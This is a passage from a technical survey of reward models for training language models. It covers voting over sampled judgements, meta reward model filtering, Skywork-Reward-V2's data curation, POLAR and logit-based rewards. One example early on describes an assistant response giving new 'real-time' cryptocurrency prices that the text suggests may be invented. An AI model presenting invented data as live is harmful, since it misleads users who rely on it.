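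*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) trains the policy to write a rubric before it answers and rewards it for following that rubric. This made its answers more consistent with its own rubrics by an average of 14.07 points. The paper concludes that, when a model has no outside rubrics to learn from, self-written rubrics are useful for guiding its answers, not for evaluating them from outside.

Better criteria don't help if the model can't apply them. Liu and colleagues examined ten of DeepSeek-GRM's errors on each benchmark and found that the principles were right in most cases but the critiques were wrong. The model had miscounted, missed a pattern or lacked expert knowledge, and sometimes it had weighted the principles badly. In one case, a user complained that the cryptocurrency prices in an earlier answer were incorrect. The first response said that it had no live data and explained where to look,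 while the second gave new "real-time" prices. DeepSeek-GRM made price accuracy its most important criterion and credited the second response for it, although it couldn't check the prices. It still preferred the first response, by 7 to 5. This counts as an error because the benchmark's label favours the second, but a reader who suspects that the new prices were invented might agree with DeepSeek-GRM.

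## Sampling several judgements and combining them

A generative reward model may judge a response wrongly in one sample and correctly in another. Developers can therefore sample several judgements of the same responses and combine them, a method known as voting@k when there are *k* samples. This needs no further training, but each extra judgement takes computation.

### Why a second sample can help

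A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Two judgements of the same responses can therefore differ in the principles they list, the errors they mention and the scores they give. A scalar reward model has no random step, so it gives a response the same score every time.

Suppose that the right response's score exceeds the wrong one's by μ on average, and that this gap varies between judgements with a standard deviation of σ. If the judgements are independent and the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, the sum of *k* judgements favours the right response with probability

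$$P(\text{correct}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\mu\sqrt{k}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. With σ at 1.5, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Average gap | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 (usually right) | 63% | 83% | 97% |
| −0.5 (usually wrong) | 37% | 17% | 3% |

Combining several sampled judgements removes errors the model makes by chance, but makes its consistent errors more certain. On a benchmark with both kinds of error, the gains and losses partly cancel. As more samples are added, accuracy levels off at the share of items on which the model's average judgement is right.

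The judgements also have to differ enough for voting to help. *VideoRewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for queries about video, attributes an earlier failure of voting mainly to a temperature of 0.2, which makes samples nearly identical. It recommends 1.0 for most models. In its own tests, taking nine votes improved a judge trained with reinforcement learning by 14.3% and a general model without that training by 5.5%.

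Much of the useful variation comes from the written reasoning. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) tested a judge that gives only a verdict, and five votes raised its accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard category from 67.21% to 67.43%. But the same judge gained 5.6 points on RewardBench 2's instruction-following items, so voting can sometimes help without written reasoning. A numeric model can also vary if its designers build in randomness. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a scoring layer that starts from random noise and gives a different number on each run, so its scores can be averaged.

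### Adding, counting and filtering

For DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues add up each response's scores. If *S*ᵢ,ⱼ is the score of response *i* in sample *j*, its final score is

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

A program shuffles the responses before each sample so that no response benefits from always coming first. Adding the scores, which run from 1 to 10, gives a finer scale than a single judgement does. Eight judgements have 73 possible totals (8 to 80), and 32 have 289. For models such as CLoud, which write a critique and then compute a number, the usual method is to average the numbers. This ranks the responses in the same order as adding them would.

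A pairwise judge names only a winner, so its votes have to be counted:

$$\hat{y}^* = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_j = y]$$

This is majority voting. It ignores how strongly each judgement preferred its winner, which makes small differences between responses harder to detect.

The third method discards weak judgements before adding up the scores from the rest. Liu and colleagues trained a separate scalar model, the meta reward model, to predict whether a judgement is correct from the query, the responses, the principles and the critique. A judgement counted as correct under the same rule used to train DeepSeek-GRM. The training examples included DeepSeek-GRM's own judgements, so the meta reward model learned from the kinds of mistakes it would need to detect. In use, it rates all *k* judgements, and a program adds up the scores from only the highest-rated ones, half by default.

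The three methods can disagree. Here are four invented judgements of two responses, with the first two rated highest by the meta reward model:

| Sample | Score for A | Score for B | Winner | Kept by the meta reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | A | Yes |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | A | Yes |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | B | No |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | B | No |
| Total, all samples | 24 | 29 | B | |
| Total, kept samples | 15 | 13 | A | |

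Summing picks B by 29 to 24, majority voting ties at two votes each, and filtering picks A by 15 to 13. The fourth sample decides the result of summing, since A would lead by 21 to 20 without it. A's low score in that sample may reflect a serious error that the other samples missed, or a misreading of A. The scores cannot show which, but the critique might, and the meta reward model takes the critique as input.

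In a real case from Liu and colleagues, a user wanted a JavaScript function that returns a sequence of numbers. One response was correct, and the other added an unwanted term at odd positions. Three judgements scored the correct and incorrect responses 8–8, 9–5 and 10–7, for a total of 27 to 20. In the 8–8 judgement, the correct formula was described as a mistake. The meta reward model rated that judgement −15.8 and the other two 1.3 and 1.7. If a logistic function converts these ratings to probabilities, as the training loss implies, the tied judgement had about a one in seven million chance of being correct, and the others 79% and 84%.

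### Measured gains

The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks. The last column gives the accuracy of a single judgement with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token instead of drawing at random.

| Reward model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples | 1 greedy judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-judge, pairwise | 67.0 | 67.6 | – | 67.8 |
| CLoud | 68.5 | 68.8 | – | 68.7 |
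| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, first training stage only | 67.8 | 69.3 | – | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B with meta reward model | – | 72.0 | 72.8 | – |

DeepSeek-GRM scores 67.9 with one sample, 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32, and adding the meta reward model raises the 32-sample score to 72.8. The pairwise judge gains only 0.6 points from eight samples, or 1.1 with weighting the votes by the probability of the verdict token.

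CLoud gains only 0.3 points from averaging because the score it gives a response hardly changes when its critique does. The scoring layer also sees the query and the response, and presumably relies mostly on those, so averaging has almost no variation to remove. This stability also has a benefit, since CLoud loses only 0.2 points when switched from greedy decoding to random sampling, while DeepSeek-GRM loses 2.0.

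DeepSeek-GRM's gains from sampling are smaller when measured against greedy decoding, which anyone who wanted only one judgement would use. Against that baseline, eight samples add 0.7 points, 32 add 1.1, and 32 with the meta reward model add 2.9. On RMB, random sampling lowered accuracy from 69.0 to 64.4 and voting over eight samples raised it to 69.5, so most of the gain from voting only recovered what random sampling had lost. The choice of baseline also affects how much of the benefit of sampling can be attributed to the second training stage. With eight samples, the fully trained model gains 1.2 points more than the first-stage model when both are measured against one random sample, but only 0.2 points more against greedy decoding.

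Voting cannot make up for knowledge that the model lacks. On the programming pairs in PPE Correctness, DeepSeek-GRM did no better than guessing with a single judgement, and it scored 49.9% with 32 votes.

Filtering helped most on that benchmark's instruction-following pairs, where it raised accuracy with 32 samples from 61.0% to 70.4%. How many judgements to keep depends on the type of query:

| Kept out of 32 | PPE Correctness | RMB | Four-benchmark average |
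|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 (no filtering) | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| 16 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| 8 | 64.7 | 69.1 | 72.7 |
| 1 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 71.5 |

Relying on the single highest-rated judgement works best when one response is objectively right, but it is clearly worse than plain voting for the preferences in RMB. The meta reward model also receives the responses, so part of its contribution may come from judging them directly. That would fit the results on PPE Correctness, where the scalar models in the same study also did better than DeepSeek-GRM.

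### Where the gains stop

Newer judges can gain much more. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had several language models separately rate each response in RewardBench 2, excluding the Ties domain, on a scale of 1 to 10. Averaging eight scores per response from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, raised its accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%. About 70% of the gain came with the first three scores. The cost rose fivefold rather than eightfold because the provider charges only once for reading the query and response.

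Part of this gain comes from breaking ties. The share of ties fell from 20.4% to 4.5%, and Lail and Markham count every tie as wrong. RewardBench 2's rule gives partial credit when the right response ties for first. Under that rule, the single-sample score could be up to 10 points higher and the eight-sample score up to 2 points higher, so much of the improvement could disappear. Breaking ties is still useful in reinforcement learning, because a policy learns nothing from equal rewards.

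GPT-5.4's judgements still varied somewhat at temperature zero, probably because of small rounding differences in the provider's hardware, and its accuracy rose from 72.5% with one sample to 77.1% with eight. One sample was about as accurate at temperature zero as at the usual setting of 1.0, so GPT-5.4's gain did not come from comparison with a weak randomly sampled baseline, as much of DeepSeek-GRM's did.

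Taking more votes from the same judge makes its verdict more stable, but not necessarily correct. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared small numbers of votes with the majority of 50 votes by the same judge. A single vote matched that majority 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about three votes on average, and 95% took 11. The majority of 50 could itself be wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also found diminishing returns, and concluded that repeated votes by one judge mainly remove sampling noise.

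Using different models as judges might seem a way around shared errors, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine did not meaningfully outperform its best member. If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, then *k* votes carry about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. By this formula, nine votes are worth two when ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation even an unlimited panel would be worth only 2.3. Repeated samples from one model share all of that model's blind spots, so they have even less chance of correcting them.

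### Whether sampling can replace model size

Liu and colleagues report that sampling can outperform a larger model. They trained versions of DeepSeek-GRM with 236 and 671 billion parameters and compared them with the 27-billion-parameter version on one benchmark, RewardBench:

| Model | Training | Judgements per item | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | First stage | 1 | 84.5 |
| 27B | First stage | 8 | 85.3 |
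| 27B | Both stages | 1 | 86.0 |
| 27B | Both stages | 32 | 88.5 |
| 27B with meta reward model | Both stages | 8 | 89.8 |
| 236B | First stage, less data | 1 | 85.3 |
| 671B | First stage, less data | 1 | 88.4 |

With 32 votes, the small model matches the largest, and with eight votes and the meta reward model it scores higher. But the larger models had no reinforcement learning, and their first training stage used only 50,000 sampled judgements, compared with 186,000 for the small one. When the small model had also completed only the first stage, it matched the 236B model with eight votes but scored 3.1 points below the 671B model, despite having a larger training set. The experiment includes no large model with full training or several votes.

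Matching the 671B model with 32 votes also took more computation. Computation per token grows with the number of parameters used, so if the judgements are of similar length, 32 from a 27B model take about as much as one from a model using 32 × 27 = 864 billion parameters. The larger model has 671 billion and uses only some of them for each token. Eight votes are equivalent to 216 billion parameters, plus the meta reward model's work, so they may or may not take less computation than one judgement by the larger model. The smaller model needs far less memory, though, which may matter more to a developer with few processors.

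Lail and Markham compared small and large models using equal numbers of samples. With eight samples each, GPT-5.4 mini scored 79.2% and the full model 81.5%. Among Anthropic's models, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 84.8% against 82.7%. Eight samples from GPT-5.4 mini cost 1.2 times as much as one from the full model, which scored 71.7%. Several samples from a cheap model can therefore be better value than one from an expensive model, although a larger model may also gain from sampling.

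### Longer reasoning in a single judgement

A developer can also spend the extra tokens on one longer judgement. To test this, Liu and colleagues ran the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 300 RewardBench items. It wrote far more tokens than DeepSeek-GRM did with one greedy judgement, but scored 84.9 to DeepSeek-GRM's 86.0. They concluded that long reasoning does not significantly improve a generalist reward model.

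The test is too weak to support that conclusion. With 300 items, the margin of error is about four points either way, and DeepSeek-R1 was not specially trained as a judge. Its category scores are more informative. It scored 95.6 on Reasoning, compared with 83.8 for DeepSeek-GRM, but only 73.3 on Safety, compared with 88.0 for DeepSeek-GRM.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, made a more direct comparison. They trained pairwise judges from the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same 6,000 preference pairs, some to write short critiques and one to reason at length. The table gives accuracy and the average number of tokens written per item, including all the votes.

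| Judge | RewardBench | Tokens | RM-Bench | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written critiques, 1 vote | 78.3 | 453 | 67.5 | 401 |
| Model-written critiques, 16 votes | 79.3 | 6,767 | 68.6 | 6,341 |
| Human-written critiques, 16 votes | 81.8 | 1,597 | 68.1 | 1,535 |
| Long reasoning, 1 judgement | 86.4 | 1,423 | 75.1 | 1,799 |

In the first two rows, 15 extra votes add about 6,000 tokens and one point of accuracy. One long judgement is more accurate than those 16 votes, by 7.1 points on RewardBench and 6.5 on RM-Bench, and uses less than a third of the tokens. It also beats the judge trained on brief human-written critiques, whose 16 votes use about the same number of tokens. The long-reasoning judge also went through an extra stage of reinforcement learning, but this does not explain its lead, because it already scored 85.4 and 75.2 before that stage. On HelpSteer3-Preference, a set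 of human preferences across varied tasks, its lead over 16 votes was only 1.1 points.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compares a 32-billion-parameter judge that reasons before giving a verdict with one trained on the same data to give a verdict immediately. Reasoning raised accuracy on RewardBench's Reasoning category from 90.9% to 98.3%, but lowered it on Chat Hard from 85.1% to 81.1%. Voting over sixteen judgements added 0.7 points to the reasoning judge's overall score and 2.6 points to that of a 7-billion-parameter version. Voting can therefore improve a judge that already reasons at length, though a strong judge has less to gain from it.

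This pattern agrees with the March 2026 work on breadth and depth, in which more criteria helped with preferences and solving the task first helped with correctness. In that work, Zhang and colleagues sampled judgements while building the training data, so the finished model covered the criteria in a single pass. Results improved as they merged more judgements into each example, up to four, the most they tried. Keeping only the ten most frequent criteria worked better than keeping all of them, so agreement between samples was useful too.

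The finished models wrote an average of 824 tokens per judgement with breadth, 702 with depth and 731 with the mixture. Eight votes with the mixture would take about 5,800 tokens. After reinforcement learning, 95% of the mixture's judgements had the structure intended for the type of query, up from 73%, although the reward depended only on the verdict.

Speed depends on more than the number of tokens. Several processors can generate eight short judgements at the same time, so Liu and colleagues expect eight samples to add little delay, whereas a long judgement has to be generated from beginning to end. Total computation still matters when a policy in training produces thousands of responses to score, and *Writing-Zero* (2025) used only two votes per comparison for this scoring.

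## Scalar reward models that gain generality from data

Writing criteria and sampling several judgements both require extra computation every time a reward model scores a response. A scalar reward model avoids most of that computation, and its form does not limit it to one domain. Developers can therefore also build a generalist by keeping the scalar model and its Bradley–Terry loss and improving the training data. The main example is Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that the Chinese company Skywork AI released in July 2025.

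In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported signs that progress had stalled. Of the 20 best open reward models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. Above a score of about 80, gains on RewardBench did not reliably lead to gains on other benchmarks. Several teams had changed the loss of an earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, and every variant had a lower average score than the original. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suspected that the preference data was limiting the models.

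### Building the preference data

The team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain text written by language models. Information-seeking and programming queries make up 73% of the collection, and creative writing makes up 4%. More than 95% of the collection is in English. The original labels varied in quality, so the team spent most of its effort deciding which ones to trust.

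The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds, starting from 80,000 pairs that Skywork had published in 2024. It worked as follows:

1. Language models describe each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a good response needs, and a guideline for judging this particular pair.
2. People check some of the pairs using these notes. They must use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they make the final decision. The results are the "gold" labels.
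3. The team trains a scalar reward model on "silver" labels, which come from language models, and tests it on the gold pairs.
4. A program looks for unchecked pairs that resemble the gold pairs the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
5. Several language models label these new pairs. Their prompt includes up to eight similar gold pairs as examples, and the team combines repeated votes from each model, then combines the models.

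In step 4, the number of similar pairs to retrieve depends on *p*, the probability that the reward model gives to the response people chose:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \leq 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A gold pair that the model gets wrong adds eight new pairs, while one that it gets right with a probability of 0.82 adds two, so most of the labelling effort goes to areas where the model is weak.

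The second stage handled the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labelling. It used the best reward model from the first stage and a "gold" reward model trained only on human-checked pairs. Language models judged a pair only if the best reward model disagreed with its original label. A pair was kept if the gold reward model agreed with the label and either the best reward model or the language models did too. This left 26 million pairs.

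People who checked a sample of the results agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of its proposed reversals. With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2024 as the filter, the rates were 69% and 57%.

Human labels made up less than half a percent of the final collection. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the team's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, they cost between $8,000 and $82,000.

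### Scores on seven benchmarks

The table compares three of the new models with two scalar models from 2024 and two generative ones. The most direct comparison is between the first column of scores and the last, because those two models have the same base and the same kind of loss, but the first was trained on only the 80,000 pairs.

| Benchmark | Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (2024) | DeepSeek-GRM-27B with meta reward model | J1-Llama-70B | Skywork-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B |
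|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1 | 95.1 | 90.4 | 93.3 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 71.8 | 76.5 | – | – | 61.3 | 78.2 | 84.1 |
| PPE preference | 62.2 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 66.3 | 65.3 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| PPE correctness | 62.5 | 64.4 | 63.2 | 72.9 | 68.3 | 75.1 | 83.4 |
| RMB | 66.6 | 70.5 | 70.3 | – | 74.5 | 81.2 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | 64.7 | 75.4 | – | 82.7 | 74.4 | 82.6 | 92.8 |
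| JudgeBench | 62.9 | 70.2 | – | 60.0 | 67.6 | 73.4 | 80.0 |
| Average | 69.1 | 73.8 | – | – | 70.9 | 79.3 | 85.8 |

The new data raised the Llama model's average by 16.7 points, but its RewardBench score by only 3.3. Style bias also fell sharply. Accuracy in RM-Bench's hard setting, where the wrong response has the more polished style, rose from 49.3% to 86.5%.

On the four benchmarks that DeepSeek-GRM's developers used, the Llama version of Skywork-V2 averages 85.9 with one forward pass per response, compared with DeepSeek-GRM's best result of 72.8. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Skywork-V2 averages 73.3, with about 1/45 as many parameters as DeepSeek-GRM.

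These results do not show that scalar scoring is better than written judgement, because the models were trained on such different amounts of data. When Liu and colleagues built both kinds of model from the same base model and similar data, their average scores were close. Written reasoning may need fewer labels, since the fast-slow model described earlier slightly outscored the Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-V2 with a tiny fraction of the training data.

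Models that reason at length kept a lead on JudgeBench. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.2 at its high-effort setting, compared with 80.0 for the best standard Skywork-V2 model:

| Subject | Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 76.6 | 59.1 | 67.5 |
| Reasoning | 75.5 | 82.7 | 89.8 |
| Mathematics | 89.3 | 80.4 | 87.5 |
| Programming | 78.6 | 92.9 | 100 |
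| Average | 80.0 | 78.8 | 86.2 |

The scalar model is ahead on knowledge and slightly ahead on mathematics, but far behind on reasoning and programming, where working through the problem exposes the error. The averages give each subject equal weight, although JudgeBench has 154 knowledge pairs and 42 programming pairs. Weighting by pairs instead shrinks the gap from 6.2 points to 2.3 (80.8 against 78.6). On the other hand, JudgeBench's usual scoring rule is stricter for language models, and newer ones such as Kimi-K3 have scored higher.

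Liu, Zeng and colleagues also combined the votes of all the language models that had labelled their data. This panel averaged 86.0, almost the same as the Llama version of Skywork-V2. The panel scored higher on the two benchmarks of correctness, by 6.2 points on PPE and 7.8 on JudgeBench, and lower on the other five. So a small scalar model had learned most of what a group of much larger models could contribute, at a tiny fraction of the cost per judgement.

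### What curation adds

More data did not help without curation. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the initial training set did not improve the model. The team also trained a separate reward model on each of about 38 public preference datasets. The best of these averaged 69.4, while a model trained on all the datasets combined scored 68.9.

A further experiment followed the eight rounds of the first stage with and without human guidance. The scores are benchmark averages.

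| Training data | Before the first round | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, no human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus pairs with reversed labels | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance adds 4.8 points here when both versions only filter the data. Reversing labels that seem wrong adds another 4.0 points with human guidance, but without it the score rises only from 74.2 to 74.5, presumably because unguided models reverse too many correct labels. The team later released an experimental 8-billion-parameter model, also trained on pairs from the 14 million the team had discarded, with their labels reversed, and it averages 88.6.

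Within a single round, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for filtering by people. Giving the language models similar human-labelled pairs as examples added 0.9 points over using them without examples. This gain is smaller than that from direct human checking, but the method is cheap enough to apply to millions of pairs.

The benefit of human checking came largely from the tools and instructions. The starting model had an average score of 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it by 0.4 points. Labels made with notes on each pair raised it by 1.1, and labels made with search engines, language models and the full protocol raised it by 3.2. Each group of labels covered different pairs, and the choice of pairs alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be chance. "Human curation"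 in this project therefore means people supervising machine-assisted checks, and the experiments do not support paying for quick, unaided preferences.

Good labels also reduce the amount of data needed. After training on about 290,000 curated pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model outscored the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Most of the remaining millions of pairs raised the score further.

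### An unexplained gap between base models

The Llama-3.1-8B version averages 6.5 points more than the Qwen3-8B version, although they have about the same size and learned from the same data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues do not explain the difference. It does not extend to smaller models:

| Base model | Average |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.8 |
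| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.8 |

The Llama models gain 8.7 points from 3 to 8 billion parameters, while the Qwen3 models gain 1.5 from 4 to 8 billion. Google's Gemma-2-9B also does better than Qwen3-8B, so the Llama family alone cannot explain the gap. The gap is widest in RM-Bench's hard setting (86.5% against 70.1%) and on RewardBench 2's instruction-following queries (66.2% against 49.1%).

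The gap disappears on one outside test, in which *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) relabelled RewardBench 2 responses with ArmoRM, an older reward model. Both versions agreed with ArmoRM's labels 72.0% of the time. This is weak evidence that the two are equally good, because ArmoRM makes many mistakes, and a better reward model should disagree with those.

Scores differ by up to ten points among the four bases with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so 85.8 is the best case for this data rather than a typical result. The data still makes a large difference with another base, Gemma-2-9B. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained that base on the 80,000 older pairs and measured 66.9 on RM-Bench, while the same base reaches 86.1 with the curated collection. The two teams' training settings may differ, but probably not enough to explain 19 points.

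### Contamination and tests outside the benchmarks

A training set of 26 million public pairs could easily include benchmark queries. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the second version of the older Skywork data removed 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench. For the new collection, the team deleted every pair that shared a run of 13 words or word-pieces with the opening query of any benchmark item. It later searched both queries and responses for runs as short as five and had a language model examine the matches, none of which turned out to be real contamination.

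Matching runs of words cannot detect paraphrased or translated queries. RewardBench 2 gives some further reassurance because most of its queries were unpublished before June 2025, and the Llama version still scores 12.3 points higher on it than its predecessor.

A broad collection can still leave out kinds of query that matter to users. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested the Llama version on 291 comparisons in which one response used stored information about the user. The model agreed with people's choices 52.9% of the time, while always picking the response that did not use the information would have scored 55.0%. It chose the response that used the information in 81.1% of cases, compared with 45.0% for people. When the researchers removed the information from the model's input, the share fell to 19.6%. The model seems to reward any use of the supplied information, whether or not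 the user would want it. Its poor result on counselling dialogues also suggests a gap in coverage.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also used their reward models to train policies. The last two columns give each policy's average score on four conversation tests.

| Reward model | Its benchmark average | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of good answers only) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
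| Skywork 8B (2024) | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork 27B (2024) | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The best policies slightly exceed the official chat versions of the same language models, which average 40.2 and 51.2. The policies rank in the same order as the reward models in both columns. However, the training queries came from the team's own preference data, and all four tests measure conversation, so the experiment does not show how well the reward models would train a policy for mathematics or programming.

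### POLAR: scoring by closeness to a reference

Skywork-V2 still needs a preference label for every pair. POLAR, which researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University also published in July 2025, gets most of its training signal from text without such labels. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, start from a known result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting. If π* is the best policy under a reward *r*, and π₀ is the policy before training, then

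$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for the query}$$

A response therefore has a high reward if the ideal policy is much more likely to write it than the starting policy is. In this sense, a reward measures the difference between two policies. The researchers inferred that a model could learn general reward skills by learning to tell policies apart.

In pre-training, one language model continues a piece of text twice, giving *a₁* and *a₂*, and a different one continues it once, giving *b*. The reward model reads the opening text with two of the continuations at a time, and its loss is

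$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(r(x, a_1, a_2) - r(x, a_1, b)\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to picking the continuation that has the same author as *a₁*, so no one has to judge which continuation is better. The formula above motivates this task but does not guarantee that learning to recognise an author will teach a model to recognise quality.

The texts came from 184 language models, including 78 checkpoints saved during the training of one of them. The 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, using 912 Nvidia H800 processors for 175 hours. A short second stage then taught it human preferences from 150,000 queries, each with three responses that people had ranked. The best response served as the reference, and the model learned to rate the second-best as closer to it than the worst was.

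In use, POLAR scores a response by comparing it with a reference answer. For the question of how many times the letter *r* occurs in "strawberry", the reference was one sentence with the correct answer of three:

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 0.69 |
| Correct, reworded | −1.34 |
| Correct, with the letters spelled out first | −6.48 |
| Correct answer after a wrong count | −9.29 |
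| Wrong, otherwise worded like the reference | −9.52 |

All the correct answers score above the wrong one, but a correct answer in a different format loses about seven points. The penalty for differing from the reference is more troubling for open-ended queries. When the prompt requested a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*, POLAR gave −6.92 to an original and apt joke. A false summary that nearly copied the reference but replaced the spice and sandworms with magic and wizards scored −7.71, close to the joke and above an accurate but humourless summary, which scored −8.65.

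#### Results

Dou and colleagues tested POLAR on RMB by giving it the best response as a reference and having it pick the better of the next two. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 81.0% on science and technology queries, compared with 54.8% for strong earlier reward models, and 85.5% on creative writing, compared with 57.9%. The overall advantage was much smaller. The 1.8-billion-parameter version, which performed about as well as the larger one on these tests, averaged 74.0%, while the 2024 Skywork 27B model scored 72.4% without a reference.

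The results in reinforcement learning are stronger. The table gives each policy's average score on 20 benchmarks of conversation, instruction following, programming, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge.

| Policy | Before training | Skywork 27B (2024) | WorldPM-72B | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.5 | 58.3 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 49.4 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
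| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

POLAR-7B does best with every policy and beats a reward model ten times its size. Part of its advantage comes from the references, which strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 1.25 million training queries. The InternLM3 policy scored 59.7 when trained with an ordinary reward model that had the same base and human rankings. Adding the reference raised the score to 60.8, and adding pre-training as well raised it to 63.2. Training the policy to imitate the reference answers directly gave a score of 56.4, so the gain required a reward model to compare those answers with the policy's own attempts.

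Pre-training was not enough by itself. Without the human rankings, POLAR-1.8B scored 66.3% on the RMB test, hardly better than the 65.5% from a standard measure of text similarity. Larger models do learn the pre-training task more easily. In runs with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the loss followed

$$L = 0.9 \times N^{-0.0425}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger has about 9% less loss. The formula predicts how well a model distinguishes authors and leaves open how much that improves its rewards.

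The paper overstates how much labelled data its 8-billion-parameter Skywork baseline used. It gives a figure of 40 million examples, but its own description of the model gives 80,000 pairs, fewer than POLAR's 150,000 examples. The tests do not include Skywork-V2, so they cannot show whether pre-training or careful curation produces the better reward model. The two approaches might also work together. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) also trained a reward model on unlabelled data before using labels, but theirs was generative.

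POLAR's need for a reference limits its generality. The model cannot score a new poem or letter until someone supplies a good one for comparison, and a single reference is only one of many good answers. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that references take extra work to obtain and suggest using several for open-ended queries. Early trials suggest that a reference from a different query with similar reasoning can work, which would make references easier to obtain for problems that share a structure.

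### Rewards from a model's own token probabilities

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, propose using an existing language model without any reward training. Before choosing a token, a language model computes a number called a logit for each option, and these numbers determine the probabilities. The proposal treats each logit as an estimate of the total reward that will follow from choosing that token. Subtracting the estimated value of the next position then gives a reward for the token itself. When these rewards are added up over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel:

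$$r(x, y) = \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes response *y* to query *x*, α is a scaling constant, and *V*(*x*) depends only on the query. The reward therefore ranks responses to the same query by how likely the model is to write them. This can work if good answers were common in the training text, but a popular misconception could receive a higher reward than a correct answer that few people give.

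With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the language model, the method scored 70.2 on RM-Bench. Prompting the same model to act as a judge scored at most 64.6, and the best of the trained reward models in the comparison, a 2024 model, scored 70.1. Within days, Skywork-V2 reached 92.8, which weakens the paper's suggestion that training a separate reward model may become unnecessary. The Qwen model had already received preference training, so the result does not show that learning to predict text is enough to produce a good reward.

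The formula also does not fit the reported results well. Every additional token lowers a response's probability, so short responses should get higher rewards. Yet accuracy was 86.9% when the correct response was more elaborate than the incorrect one, and only 49.4% when it was less elaborate. The score used in the experiment may therefore include adjustments that are not in the formula.

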